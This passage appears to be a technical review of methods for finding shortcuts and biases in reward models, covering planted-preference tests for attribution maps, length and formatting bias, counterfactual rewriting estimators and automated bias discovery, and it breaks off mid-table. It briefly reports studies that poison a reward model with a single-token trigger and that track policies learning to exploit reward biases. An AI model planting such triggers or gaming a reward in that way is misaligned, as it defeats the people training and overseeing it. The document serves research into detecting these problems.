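*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) uses grammar to identify which word should matter. The subject of an English sentence determines the form of the verb, so annotators can mark the subject. But this assumes that the model relies on the subject, and it might use some other clue to produce the right form. With a planted shortcut, the experimenter can check which clue the model uses.

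*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests attribution to a language model's internal features rather than to tokens. It uses 100 pairs of texts that differ by one known edit and measures how often a method ranks an affected feature above an unrelated one, where guessing gives 0.5. SHAP scored 0.79 when the edit inserted something, but only 0.51 to 0.52 when the edit removed something. The model had no planted shortcut, but the weak result for removals is relevant to detecting a reward model's preference against hedging phrases.

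Among studies of reward models, *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) comes closest to the 2021 protocol. It poisons the training data so that one meaningless token reverses the model's preferences, then uses sparse autoencoders to look for the problem. A known, single-token shortcut like this is the easiest of the cases that Bastings and colleagues tried, and it is far more conspicuous than a mild preference for bold text or long answers.

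Other recent work generates verbal hypotheses instead of maps, which is a more promising way to find unknown shortcuts. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) has a language model propose surface patterns as small executable tests. The method keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data, then edits each one out of real examples and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. For classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, this confirmed 9 of 10 patterns on BERT but only 6 on RoBERTa, a closely related model trained on the same data. On film reviews it confirmed none. Because the method can return no patterns, it has at least a chance of avoiding false alarms. On RewardBench 2, a preference dataset, Ravuru and Srivastava ran only the search for correlations, so that result describes the data and not any reward model.

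In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to propose which behaviours a reward model favours. They test each proposal by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. For the reward model FsfairX, their best explainer's proposals passed both tests 48% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-4o. These tests can expose a false explanation, but counting the real preferences the explainer missed requires models with known preferences.

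### A planted-preference test for reward models

Nobody appears to have compared attribution methods on reward models with planted preferences for a word, a formatting habit and length. The test proposed here keeps the 2021 protocol's ground truth and adds the control motivated by the 2022 results.

The experimenter would start with 50,000 ordinary preference pairs, chosen so that the longer response wins half the time and so does the more heavily formatted one. Without this step, every model in the experiment might learn a natural preference for length. The experimenter would then add 10,000 pairs, the same 20% as in the original protocol, and change one randomly chosen response in each:

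- **Word:** insert an uncommon but ordinary word, such as "notably", where it fits the grammar.
- **Formatting:** put one phrase in bold.
- **Length:** add sentences that contain no new information.

Each change would go into a separate training set. In the planted version, the changed response is always the chosen one. In the control version, the added pairs keep their original human labels, so the changed response is chosen about half the time. The two versions contain the same texts and differ only in the labels of about half the added pairs. This is a stricter control than a model trained without the planted feature, because both models train on the same examples of it.

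Length needs extra care because the model might learn to reward the filler sentences rather than length. Both responses in a pair should contain filler, but in different amounts and with varied wording. The test set should lengthen responses in other ways, such as with repeated passages or long quotations. If the model also scores those longer versions higher, it has learned something close to length.

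The next step is to confirm what each model learned by scoring held-out responses with and without the change. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses similar pairs, such as a concise answer and a version lengthened with redundant phrases, to measure how strongly existing preference models favour a feature. The accuracy check from the classifier protocol would be misleading here, because a control model that adds just 0.001 to the score of every changed response would score each one above its original and appear to have learned the shortcut perfectly. The experimenter should measure the average difference in score instead. The threshold might be at least 1 for the planted models (a preference probability of 0.73) and at most 0.1 in either direction for the controls (a probability of at most 0.52 for the favoured version).

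Each preference needs its own definition of a hit:

| Planted preference | What counts as a hit | The same measure on the control |
|---|---|---|
| Word | The word has the largest positive share in the response | How often the word still comes first |
| Bold phrase | The pair of bold markers, removed as a unit, has the largest positive share | How often the markers still come first |
| Length | The shares of all added tokens sum to roughly the true difference in reward | How large the sum is when the true difference is near zero |

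Suppose the longer version of a response scores 1.5 higher and the added tokens' shares sum to 1.2. The method has then recovered 80% of the length effect. Replacement methods should recover almost none of it, as in the example with 100 and 300 tokens. This test doesn't work for the gradient norm, the best method on BERT, because its scores aren't in units of reward.

Evaluations should report hits and false alarms side by side. Suppose one method ranks the planted word first in 95% of responses for the planted model and 60% for the control, while another does so in 80% and 5%. The first method has the higher hit rate, but its maps give little evidence of whether a model uses the word. The second is much more useful for an audit.

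A single control model can't establish a low false-alarm rate. If a method raises no alarms on 10 controls, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-alarm rate is still about 26%. With 30 controls, the limit is about 10%. Models with a different planted preference can also serve as controls if the experimenter confirms that they lack the preference being tested. For example, a test for a bold-text preference should not raise an alarm on a model trained to reward only the word "notably".

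The strength of the preference should also vary. Adebayo and colleagues tested only models with a very strong dependence or almost none, while real preferences for style are often moderate. If the changed response wins 70% of the added pairs instead of all of them, a model that can use only the planted feature in those pairs does best by adding about 0.85 to the reward. Repeating the test at 60%, 70% and 100% would show how strong a preference must be for each method to detect it.

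Varying how closely the planted feature correlates with real quality would also help. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains policies on rewards with known biases. The policies began to exploit some biases by step 68 and others only by step 478. Exploitation started later when responses that showed the bias were less likely to complete the real task. The shortcuts that do harm soonest may therefore be the hardest to separate from good answers, and a test with randomly placed words would miss this difficulty.

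Some planted preferences should depend on context, as the token-in-context shortcut does. Examples could come from a list of 52 reward-model biases that *Diff Mining* (2026) reproduces from an earlier auditing exercise. An analyst who looked only at English responses would miss, for example, the preference for colour words in Spanish responses and the preference for Korean responses that put every sentence in its own paragraph.

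In the last, blind part of the test, analysts would receive maps from planted and control models in random order, without a list of possible shortcuts. They would name any preference they found or report none, then test each suspicion by changing the feature in new responses. A comparison group would get only the responses and their rewards. If that group named the length preference just as often, the maps would not have helped analysts find it.

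## Measuring how reward varies with length and formatting

An ordinary reward model has no planted shortcut to check an attribution map against. The nearest substitute is to measure how its scores vary with length and formatting across many responses, which requires only the texts and their scores. If answers to the same prompt score about 2 points higher when they are 200 tokens longer, the totals of their attribution maps should differ by a similar amount.

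### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Hard questions usually need longer answers than easy ones, and a reward model may score answers to hard questions lower because more of them contain mistakes. Pooling answers to different prompts therefore mixes the effect of difficulty with the effect of length. In the following example, each cell gives an answer's length and its reward:

| Prompt | Short answer | Medium answer | Long answer |
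|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 40 words, 2.0 | 60 words, 2.2 | 80 words, 2.4 |
| Hard question | 240 words, 0.0 | 260 words, 0.2 | 280 words, 0.4 |

Within each question, the reward rises by 0.01 per word and its correlation with length is 1. But the correlation across all six answers is −0.95, and a straight line fitted to them falls by 0.0095 per word. Anyone who pooled the prompts would conclude that the model penalises length. If the hard question had the higher scores instead, pooling would exaggerate the model's preference for longer answers.

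One can avoid this by subtracting each prompt's average length and score from those of its answers before pooling them, or by computing a correlation for each prompt and averaging the results. A correlation from only eight answers has a standard error of about 0.38 when the true value is zero, so a single prompt's correlation is nearly useless. Averaging over 500 prompts reduces the standard error to about 0.02.

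The slope measures how much reward changes per extra word, while the correlation measures how closely reward follows length. A model that adds 0.001 points per word and ignores everything else has a correlation of 1 with length, yet 200 extra words add only 0.2 points. A model that adds 0.01 points per word but also gives large rewards for correctness could have a much lower correlation, although the same 200 words add 2 points. The slope is the right number to compare with an attribution map because it is in units of reward.

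### Length in the reward models of 2023

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured the correlation between length and reward within prompts. They trained reward models on three datasets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions, with human labels), Stack (answers to technical questions, with user votes as labels) and RLCD (dialogues with responses that a language model generated to be better or worse). They then computed the correlation within sets of eight answers to the same prompt and averaged it over the sets.

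They also trained reward models on balanced data. To balance a dataset, they grouped the pairs by difference in length, in ten-token intervals, and removed pairs until the longer response won as often as the shorter one in each group.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won, original data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation with length, original data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
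| Correlation with length, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy, original data | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |

Reward scores can correlate strongly with length even when the preference labels favour longer responses only slightly. In WebGPT, the longer response is preferred in 55.7% of pairs, so a reward model that used only which response was longer would score it just 0.23 points higher, the log odds of 55.7 to 44.3. If the model had learned little else, most of the variation in its scores would still follow length. Singhal and colleagues found signs of this when they tracked reward differences during training. Most differences stayed close to zero, and the few large ones mostly favoured the longer response, including in pairs where the shorter one was preferred.

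Balancing removed the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT, but accuracy fell almost to chance, so the model seems to have learned little besides length. On RLCD, the correlation barely changed even though length no longer predicted the labels, so the model may have been rewarding something that takes more words, such as detail.

Adding a different kind of training pair, which ranks a response to the right prompt above a response to another prompt, worked better. The correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.43, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

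### How much a length-only reward reproduced

Singhal and colleagues also asked how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning came from length. They replaced the reward model with the formula

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

where L is a target length. On WebGPT, L was 156 tokens, so an answer of 100 tokens scored 0.64 and one of 156 tokens scored 1. Language models acting as judges then compared answers from each trained policy with those of the starting policy. The table gives the trained policy's win rate, along with the result of sampling eight answers from the starting policy and keeping the longest.

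| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Policy trained on length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight answers, no training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length-only reward reproduced 6 of the 8 points gained on WebGPT and the whole gain on the other two datasets. Even if the judges favour long answers, that can't fully explain these gains, because on WebGPT the policy trained on length won 56% of the time with answers averaging 118 tokens, while the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time.

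Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty is responsible, because it discourages repetitive filler and so pushes the policy towards more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, the win rates on WebGPT and RLCD fell to 53% and 51%. A reward that depends only on length can therefore improve content, which makes a reward model's correlation with length harder to interpret.

They also estimated how much of the increase in reward came from length by grouping answers into buckets of 20 tokens and comparing the average reward in each bucket before and after training. On WebGPT, the overall reward rose by 0.82, but the average rise within buckets was only 0.02, so about 2% of the increase came from something other than length. That share was 53% on Stack and 27% on RLCD. These estimates are rough because training made answers on WebGPT and Stack so much longer that few buckets contained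 answers from both before and after training. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer, the shares were 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD.

Each length bucket also combines answers to different prompts. A 200-token answer from the starting policy probably comes from a prompt that needs a long answer, while the trained policy may write 200 tokens for almost any prompt. The reward change within a bucket can therefore reflect a change in the mix of prompts.

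### Subtracting the length trend

If the scores follow a trend with length, one can estimate that trend and remove it. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that the reward is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. They fit a smooth curve f to the scores of many responses and correct the difference between two responses of lengths ℓ₁ and ℓ₂:

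corrected difference = D − (f(ℓ₁) − f(ℓ₂)).

The method estimates the curve's value at a given length by fitting a straight line to responses of similar length, giving the closest ones the most weight. It then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. Suppose the curve is 1.0 at 500 characters and 1.6 at 1,500. If a 1,500-character response originally scores 0.4 points higher than a 500-character one, the corrected difference is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the shorter response now scores higher.

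The correction is valid only if the true rewards of long and short responses are equal on average. Huang and colleagues state this assumption, but it is a strong one. In the earlier example, the reward model gives 0.5 per correct fact and nothing for length. A curve of its scores against length rises by 1 point between 60 and 100 words, so the correction gives both answers the same score and removes the reward for facts.

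Adding the number of facts to the regression would not help in this example. Each fact takes 20 words, so the regression can't distinguish a reward of 0.5 per fact from 0.025 per word. It could separate the two only if the data also contained long answers with few facts.

The curve also pools responses to different prompts. Subtracting a single straight line fitted to the six answers in the first table would raise the slope within each prompt from 0.01 to 0.0195 per word, nearly doubling the preference for length. A local curve could avoid the error in that example because the answers to the two questions don't overlap in length, but answers to real prompts usually do.

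Huang and colleagues applied the method to 33 reward models on RewardBench, a collection of preference pairs. The average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.293 to 0.023. This was almost guaranteed, because they fitted the curve and measured the correlation on the same responses. Accuracy also rose for most models, which is better evidence for the method. The largest average gain, 3.11 points, came from a variant that subtracts 0.001 from the reward for each character before fitting the curve. Without this penalty, the regression made five models slightly less accurate.

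Their other test compares answers to the same questions. They used existing answers from five language models, each given a normal prompt, a prompt to be as detailed as possible, and a prompt to be concise. They computed how much each language model's win rate varied across the three prompts, a quantity called gameability. Across eight reward models with a strong length bias, gameability was 9.0% to 11.8% after the regression and 12.1% to 37.8% after a fixed length penalty. One penalty can't suit every reward model because their rewards have different scales.

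The same method works for formatting, with the number of headers, lists and bold phrases in place of length. This raised accuracy on RewardBench by 1.86 points on average. But formatted answers also tend to be longer, so part of that gain may come from correcting for length.

*Loose Lips Sink Ships* (2023), an earlier paper, trains a main network alongside a smaller one that is meant to absorb the effect of length. With this method too, it is difficult to decide how much of the reward for longer answers is deserved.

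### Crossing correctness with style

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, built a test that varies correctness and style separately. For each prompt, it has a correct and an incorrect response, each in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. (For safety prompts, "correct" means refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.) Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons:

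| | Incorrect, concise | Incorrect, detailed | Incorrect, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the Normal comparisons, both responses have the same style. In the Easy comparisons, the correct response has the more elaborate style, and in the Hard comparisons, the incorrect response does. A reward model whose scores didn't depend on style would have about the same accuracy in all three groups, while one that rewarded only elaborate style would get nearly 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard.

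In one example, the question is about Schrödinger's cat. A correct answer that mentions quantum superposition scored 4.48, and the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" scored 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66, an increase of 0.19 points, compared with the 0.01-point difference between the correct and wrong terms.

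Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 models in 2024. These four show the range of results:

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the highest average accuracy but did worse than chance on Hard. Its accuracies correspond to log odds of 2.09 on Easy, 1.08 on Normal and −0.14 on Hard. The log odds fall by roughly 1.1 when the elaborate style moves from the correct response to neither, and by roughly the same amount when it moves from neither to the incorrect response. Each drop is about as large as the log odds on Normal, where the responses differ only in correctness, so style affected the model's choices about as much as correctness did. The comparison is rough because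 the accuracies are averages over chat, mathematics, code and safety.

SOLAR did better on Hard than on Easy, so it favoured the plainer style. Some newer reward models also penalise verbosity, so the direction of a style preference needs checking for every model.

The concise and detailed responses differ in content as well as style. Liu and colleagues had a language model summarise the detailed responses to make the concise ones. In the chat domain, this cut correct responses from an average of 351 tokens to 40, which must have removed a lot of information. A model that scores a detailed answer with one error higher than a short correct one may be rewarding the other facts in the detailed answer.

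Markdown is also hard to separate from length. The plain and formatted versions were meant to have the same content, but the correct responses to safety prompts average 172 tokens in plain text and 385 with Markdown. For mathematics, the averages are 500 and 720. Estimating the effect of formatting alone from these comparisons would require accounting for the additional tokens.

### Pairs that a reward model has to memorise

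Length can have a different effect on pairs a model has trained on than on new ones. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same reward model on 25 overlapping parts of a dataset. Each preference pair was in 20 of the parts and missing from the other five. They defined memorisation as

average P(chosen beats rejected) with the pair in training − average P(chosen beats rejected) without it.

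Suppose a model prefers long answers, but people chose the shorter answer in a particular pair. The model might give their choice a probability of 0.8 if it trained on that pair and 0.4 if it didn't, so memorisation is the difference, 0.4. For a pair in which people chose the longer answer, the probabilities might be 0.90 and 0.85. Memorisation is then only 0.05, because the model's general preference for long answers already predicts the label.

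Verhoeven and colleagues found this pattern on two datasets of human preferences, PRISM and Community. They described each pair by the differences between its responses in 84 features, including length, complexity, tone and refusals, together with information about the users and the models that wrote the responses. They then trained a small network to predict memorisation from these differences and used SHAP to estimate how much each one contributed to the predictions. Memorisation tended to be low when the chosen response was longer or more complex and high when it was shorter or simpler. The models also generalised to responses that complied with the request but had to memorise cases in which people preferred a refusal.

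A second analysis started without a list of features and used a sparse autoencoder to find them in the differences between responses. On PRISM, the most heavily memorised pairs often had very short chosen responses, some only one word long. The results for Community were less clear, perhaps because one language model wrote all the responses to each prompt.

Length bias should be measured on responses from outside the reward model's training data. A model that has memorised the exceptions to its general preference for length will look less biased on its training pairs than on new ones. A policy in training writes new responses all the time, and the general preference applies to those.

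On PRISM, however, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which of 21 language models had written each response, rather than the response's length. The reward models seem to have learned to recognise the style of language models that people tended to like. A correlation with length could partly reflect this if the popular models also wrote longer answers. Comparing several answers from the same language model would remove that explanation.

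Verhoeven and colleagues describe their results as associations, not causal estimates. The SHAP values explain the small network that predicts memorisation, not the reward model itself. That network accounted for only 39% of the variance in memorisation on PRISM and 33% on Community. Each estimate for unseen pairs comes from only five training runs, so some of the unexplained variance is probably noise. The main experiments used a 1-billion-parameter model, although a smaller experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

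### Shortcuts in the data and shortcuts in the model

Ravuru and Srivastava also looked for shortcuts in RewardBench 2's preference data without scoring any responses, using the pattern search from UNMASK. The search measures each pattern by an odds ratio, which is the odds of a label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

The patterns differed greatly among the benchmark's six parts. In the Focus part, length and heavy formatting predicted rejection, so a reward model that favors long answers should do badly there. Markdown headers predicted the label in the part on factual accuracy, and an instructional opening predicted it in mathematics. In the part on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests. A reward model's overall accuracy can therefore hide a length bias that raises its accuracy on one part and lowers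 it on another.

The strongest pattern was an apologetic refusal in the safety part, with an odds ratio of 161. But refusing is often the right response to a harmful request, so this pattern is at most partly a shortcut. The search can find patterns that predict the label, but someone has to decide whether they are legitimate.

A pattern in the data also does not necessarily influence a model trained on it. In experiments on whether one sentence follows from another, Ravuru and Srivastava found that "always" or "every" in the first sentence together with "never" or "no" in the second had an odds ratio of 10 for contradiction. Yet when they edited this pattern out of real examples, they found that neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on it. Reward models may likewise not rely on the patterns in RewardBench 2.

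A related check is to train a classifier on style alone and measure how well it predicts the labels. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) does this for a benchmark in which the chosen response meets a particular user's criteria and the rejected one is designed not to. One classifier used only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of". The other used the number of tokens, the number and average length of sentences, the variety of words and the amount of punctuation. Their accuracies ranged from 61% to 65% across three subject areas.

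Ma and colleagues also had a language model paraphrase every response, changing the vocabulary and sentence structure but not the meaning. The average accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. They conclude that the reward models don't rely on superficial style in this benchmark.

The paraphrase test is good evidence against reliance on particular words or stock phrases. It is weaker evidence about length, since a paraphrase that keeps all the content is usually about as long as the original. The classifiers' results are also less reassuring than they sound, because the six reward models were right only 60% to 68% of the time. Nearly the same accuracy could be reached using style alone, though the classifiers had the advantage of training on this benchmark's own data.

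A more informative test would split the pairs by whether the style classifier predicts them correctly. If a reward model were right on 75% of the pairs the classifier gets right and 50% of the rest, its overall accuracy would be about 66%. The gap between the two groups, however, would suggest that it uses similar cues. Such a gap could also arise without any use of style, because responses that meet a user's criteria may naturally differ in style. Ruling that out requires changing a response's style while keeping its content the same.

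## Estimating the effect of one attribute by controlled rewriting

To find out whether a reward model rewards length itself, one can tell a language model to make a response longer or shorter and change nothing else, then score both versions with the reward model. The new version is called a counterfactual rewrite. The correlations in the previous section compare different responses, whereas this method compares two versions of the same response. If the rewrite changes only the length, any difference in reward must come from length.

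### The average effect

Write y(1) for the long version of a response and y(0) for a short version that is otherwise identical. The average effect of length on the reward is

average of [ r(x, y(1)) − r(x, y(0)) ]

over many prompts and responses. Statisticians call this the average treatment effect. Both versions answer the same prompt, so the arbitrary offset C(x) cancels.

This average can reveal effects that a token map misses, such as those of length or a missing hedge, because it doesn't divide the reward among tokens. However, it doesn't show where in the response the effect arises.

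A model can be sensitive to length even when the average effect is near zero. If 200 extra tokens raise the scores of explanations by 0.5 points and lower the scores of answers to simple factual questions by 0.5 points, the average over equal numbers of both is zero. The effect can also depend on the original length. A model that rewards length only up to 200 tokens will score a 100-token answer higher when its length doubles, but won't score a 400-token answer lower when it is cut to 200. Separate averages for originally short and originally long responses, and for different kinds of prompt, are therefore worth reporting.

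### Rewriting twice

Language models rarely change only what the instruction asks for. They also correct typos, tidy the formatting and alter the tone. Suppose a long response contains typos that cost it 0.8 points, and a rewriter shortens it and then lengthens it again:

| Version | Length | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Long | Yes | 4.2 |
| Rewrite | Short | No | 4.5 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Long | No | 5.0 |

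Both rewrites are free of typos, so comparing them gives the effect of length alone, 5.0 − 4.5 = +0.5. The naive comparison of the original with its rewrite gives 4.2 − 4.5 = −0.3, and the model appears to penalise long answers because this difference combines the gain of 0.5 from length with a loss of 0.8 from typos.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, turn this idea into an estimator (the name stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator). Let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of y to attribute value w, where 1 means long and 0 means short. For the n₁ responses that were long to begin with, the estimated effect is

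E₁ = (1/n₁) Σ [ r(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(x, Re(y, 0)) ],

and for the n₀ responses that were short, it is

E₀ = (1/n₀) Σ [ r(x, Re(y, 1)) − r(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) ].

The overall estimate is the weighted average (n₁E₁ + n₀E₀) / (n₁ + n₀). Neither formula contains the score of an original response.

A little algebra shows when the second rewrite is worth its cost. Suppose the true effect is τ, a share p of the originals are long, and the rewriter's tidying adds s₁ points to long originals and s₀ points to short ones. Comparing originals with single rewrites then gives, on average,

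τ − p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₀.

If there are as many long originals as short ones and the rewriter tidies both equally, the errors cancel and one rewrite is enough. If only the long originals have typos, as in the example, the estimate from one rewrite is 0.4 points too low. The second rewrite is therefore most useful when the flaws the rewriter repairs are more common in one group than in the other.

### What has to hold for the errors to cancel

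Reber and colleagues prove that the estimates are correct on average under two assumptions, both of which can fail when the attribute is length. They also prove that the estimates' random error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of responses.

One assumption is that the rewriter's unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. This holds if the rewriter corrects typos every time, but not if it adds headings whenever it lengthens a text and drops them whenever it shortens one. If the reward model gives 0.3 points for headings, the estimate in the example rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and further rewriting won't correct the error.

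The other assumption is that the reward is a sum of two parts, one that depends on the attribute and one that depends on the unintended changes. Suppose typos lower the reward by 0.8 points in a long text but only 0.2 in a short one. The short version of the original would score 4.3 with its typos, so the effect of length on the text as written would be 4.2 − 4.3 = −0.1. The double rewrite would still give +0.5, which is the effect on clean text.

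The estimate uses only scores for text in the rewriter's style. A reward model might respond differently to length in human-written text, so it would be sensible to repeat the measurement with another rewriter.

### Tests with a known answer

To check the method against a known answer, Reber and colleagues estimated the effect of starting a film review with a vowel, which should be irrelevant to its score. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews, and scored every version with the reward model FsfairX. One original review scored −7.6, and both of its rewrites scored −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate, which compares the original with a rewrite, is therefore −2.0 for this review, while the double-rewrite estimate, which compares the two rewrites, is 0. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as they added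 more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

In another test, they estimated the effect of length on a sentiment classifier's scores, an effect that should also be near zero. They built 11 sets of about 9,000 film reviews each. The share of positive reviews that were long rose from 50% in the first set to 100% in the last. The effect estimated by comparing the average scores of long and short reviews grew with this share. Both rewriting estimates stayed near zero, though the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards.

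An attribute with a real effect is a harder test, because a method that always returned zero would do well on the other two. Using a dataset with human ratings of helpfulness, Reber and colleagues made helpful answers increasingly likely to be complex. The double-rewrite estimate of helpfulness's effect on ArmoRM's score stayed nearly constant, while the estimate from comparing averages rose. The true effect is unknown, so this test shows only that the double-rewrite estimate is stable.

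### The effect of length on real reward models

Reber and colleagues then applied the method to FsfairX, ArmoRM and an NCSOFT model designed to reduce several biases, including length bias. For all three, the estimated effect of length was much larger when they compared the average rewards of long and short responses than when they used rewriting. Rewriting also showed a smaller improvement on length from FsfairX to the NCSOFT model than the averages did, and the NCSOFT model may have come to penalise complexity. They conclude that length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation.

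The examples that they print give a reason for caution. They list ArmoRM's scores for eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of questions that people asked on an internet forum. The averages are as follows:

| Original answers | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four short answers | 0.109 | 0.138 (longer) | 0.134 (shorter again) |
| Four long answers | 0.123 | 0.114 (shorter) | 0.114 (longer again) |

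With single rewrites, the longer version scores higher in all eight cases, by 0.019 on average. With double rewrites, it scores higher in five of the eight, by 0.002 on average, which could easily be due to chance.

Tidying can explain the pattern for the short answers, because the rewriter capitalised sentences and cleaned up a list, and the second rewrite kept those improvements. It doesn't explain why the long answers' scores fell, since tidying should have raised them too. A more likely explanation is that shortening removed information and lengthening didn't restore it. If so, the double rewrite compares two texts with similar information, which is closer to the effect of length alone, while the single rewrite also includes the value of the lost facts.

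The small difference could also mean that the second rewrite changed the length less than the first. The formulas treat length as either long or short, so they don't distinguish a pair of texts with 180 and 150 words from a pair with 180 and 60. Anyone using the method for length should record the number of tokens in each version and report the change in reward per 100 tokens.

Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost Reber and colleagues only about $60. Finding an instruction that works takes more effort. When a response was itself a question, the rewriter often answered it instead of rewriting it. When the researchers asked for a negative version of a neutral question about folding clothes, the result contained the phrase "annoyingly the same size".

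### Which changes flip a preference

An average effect doesn't explain why a reward model preferred one particular response to another. To explain individual preferences, Jiang and colleagues search for rewrites that reverse them. For each of 15 attributes, they prompt a language model first to identify the parts of the response relevant to that attribute, and then to modify those parts to make the response better or worse in that respect.

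Suppose the reward model scores response A at 2.0 and response B at 1.4. If a less verbose version of A scores 1.2, the model now prefers B. The rewrite is then a counterfactual explanation, since changing the attribute was enough to reverse the choice. If the less verbose version scores 1.7 instead, the preference for A holds despite the change. Similarly, a rewrite of B reverses the preference if it scores above 2.0. Together, the rewrites that reverse the preference and those that don't show roughly how much the responses can change before the model's choice does.

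To measure sensitivity across a dataset, Jiang and colleagues compute each attribute's preference flip rate, which is the share of its rewrites that reverse the original choice. They compare two reward models by ranking the attributes by flip rate for each and calculating Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of attributes in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

Fifteen attributes form 105 pairs. If two models rank 84 pairs in the same order and 21 in the opposite order, τ is 0.6. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no overall agreement.

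Flip rates depend on how close the original scores were. A rewrite that lowers A's score by 0.3 flips the preference if A led by 0.1 but not if it led by 0.6. A reward model with wide margins between responses will therefore have low flip rates even if each attribute changes its scores a lot. Comparing rankings of attributes reduces this problem, because the margins are the same for all of a model's attributes, but the change in reward is a better measure of sensitivity.

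The instruction is a bigger problem for length bias because it asks for a better or worse response, not a neutral change. A rewriter that makes answers worse by changing their verbosity may pad one and cut necessary detail from another. A high flip rate for verbosity would show that the reward model reacts to such changes, but not that it rewards length, and many of the flips could be correct.

### Attributes that nobody listed

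Both methods can test only attributes that the researcher has chosen in advance. He and colleagues' RewardExplainer, described earlier, avoids this limit by training a language model, the explainer, to propose attributes from pairs of responses. They call these proposals mechanisms. GPT-4o writes the explainer's first training examples.

Each proposal is tested with two counterfactual edits and passes only if adding the behaviour raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward. Before the edits, a language model checks that the behaviour is clearly present in the higher-scoring response and absent or much weaker in the other, and quotes the relevant passages for the editor.

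He and colleagues then train the explainer to prefer proposals that passed both edits to proposals that didn't.

Testing in both directions gives some protection against the effect of the rewriter's own style. Suppose that style changes the reward by s points in every edit, and the behaviour itself adds m points. The reward changes by m + s when the rewriter adds the behaviour and by −m + s when it removes it. Both changes have the right sign only if m is larger than the size of s, so a behaviour with no effect can't pass because of the rewriter's style alone. However, a behaviour that really adds 0.3 points would fail if the style added 0.5. The filter also uses only the sign of each change, so if edits moved the reward up or down at random, a meaningless proposal would pass both tests a quarter of the time.

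As a baseline, He and colleagues had GPT-4o pick three attributes for each pair from Jiang and colleagues' list. These attributes passed both tests 19% to 23% of the time across three reward models, compared with 41% to 48% for the best trained explainer. Broad attributes such as clarity are hard to add or remove with a small edit, which probably explains part of the gap.

To look for biases, He and colleagues generated mechanisms for 50 response pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, filtered them, and grouped the rest. They identified six candidate biases and illustrated each with a rewrite of the six-word answer "You can expect around 70% accuracy":

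| Candidate bias | Change in the example | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Repeats the answer in a second sentence | 24 |
| Polished prestige style | Uses "anticipate" and "approximately" | 9 |
| Contextual mirroring | Restates the accuracy before the update | 18 |
| Scope broadening | Mentions precision and recall | 23 |
| Assertive decisiveness | Replaces "can" with "should" | 6 |
| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | Adds "80–90% confidence" | 20 |

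Five of the six rewrites are longer than the original. For the filter, the editor is instructed to preserve length, but if it doesn't, a preference for longer text alone could make several of these mechanisms pass. One could check this by padding the control version to the same length. The last example also changes more than style, because nothing in the prompt supports a confidence of 80% to 90%.

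He and colleagues next used the candidate biases to retrain reward models. They kept the chosen response in each preference pair, rewrote the rejected one to display a bias, and discarded pairs in which the chosen response was no longer clearly better. For comparison, they trained the same models on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to superficial cues, and JudgeBench tests general ability. Each cell gives the score before retraining, after ordinary data, and after targeted data:

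| Reward model | RewardHackBench | Its style category | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
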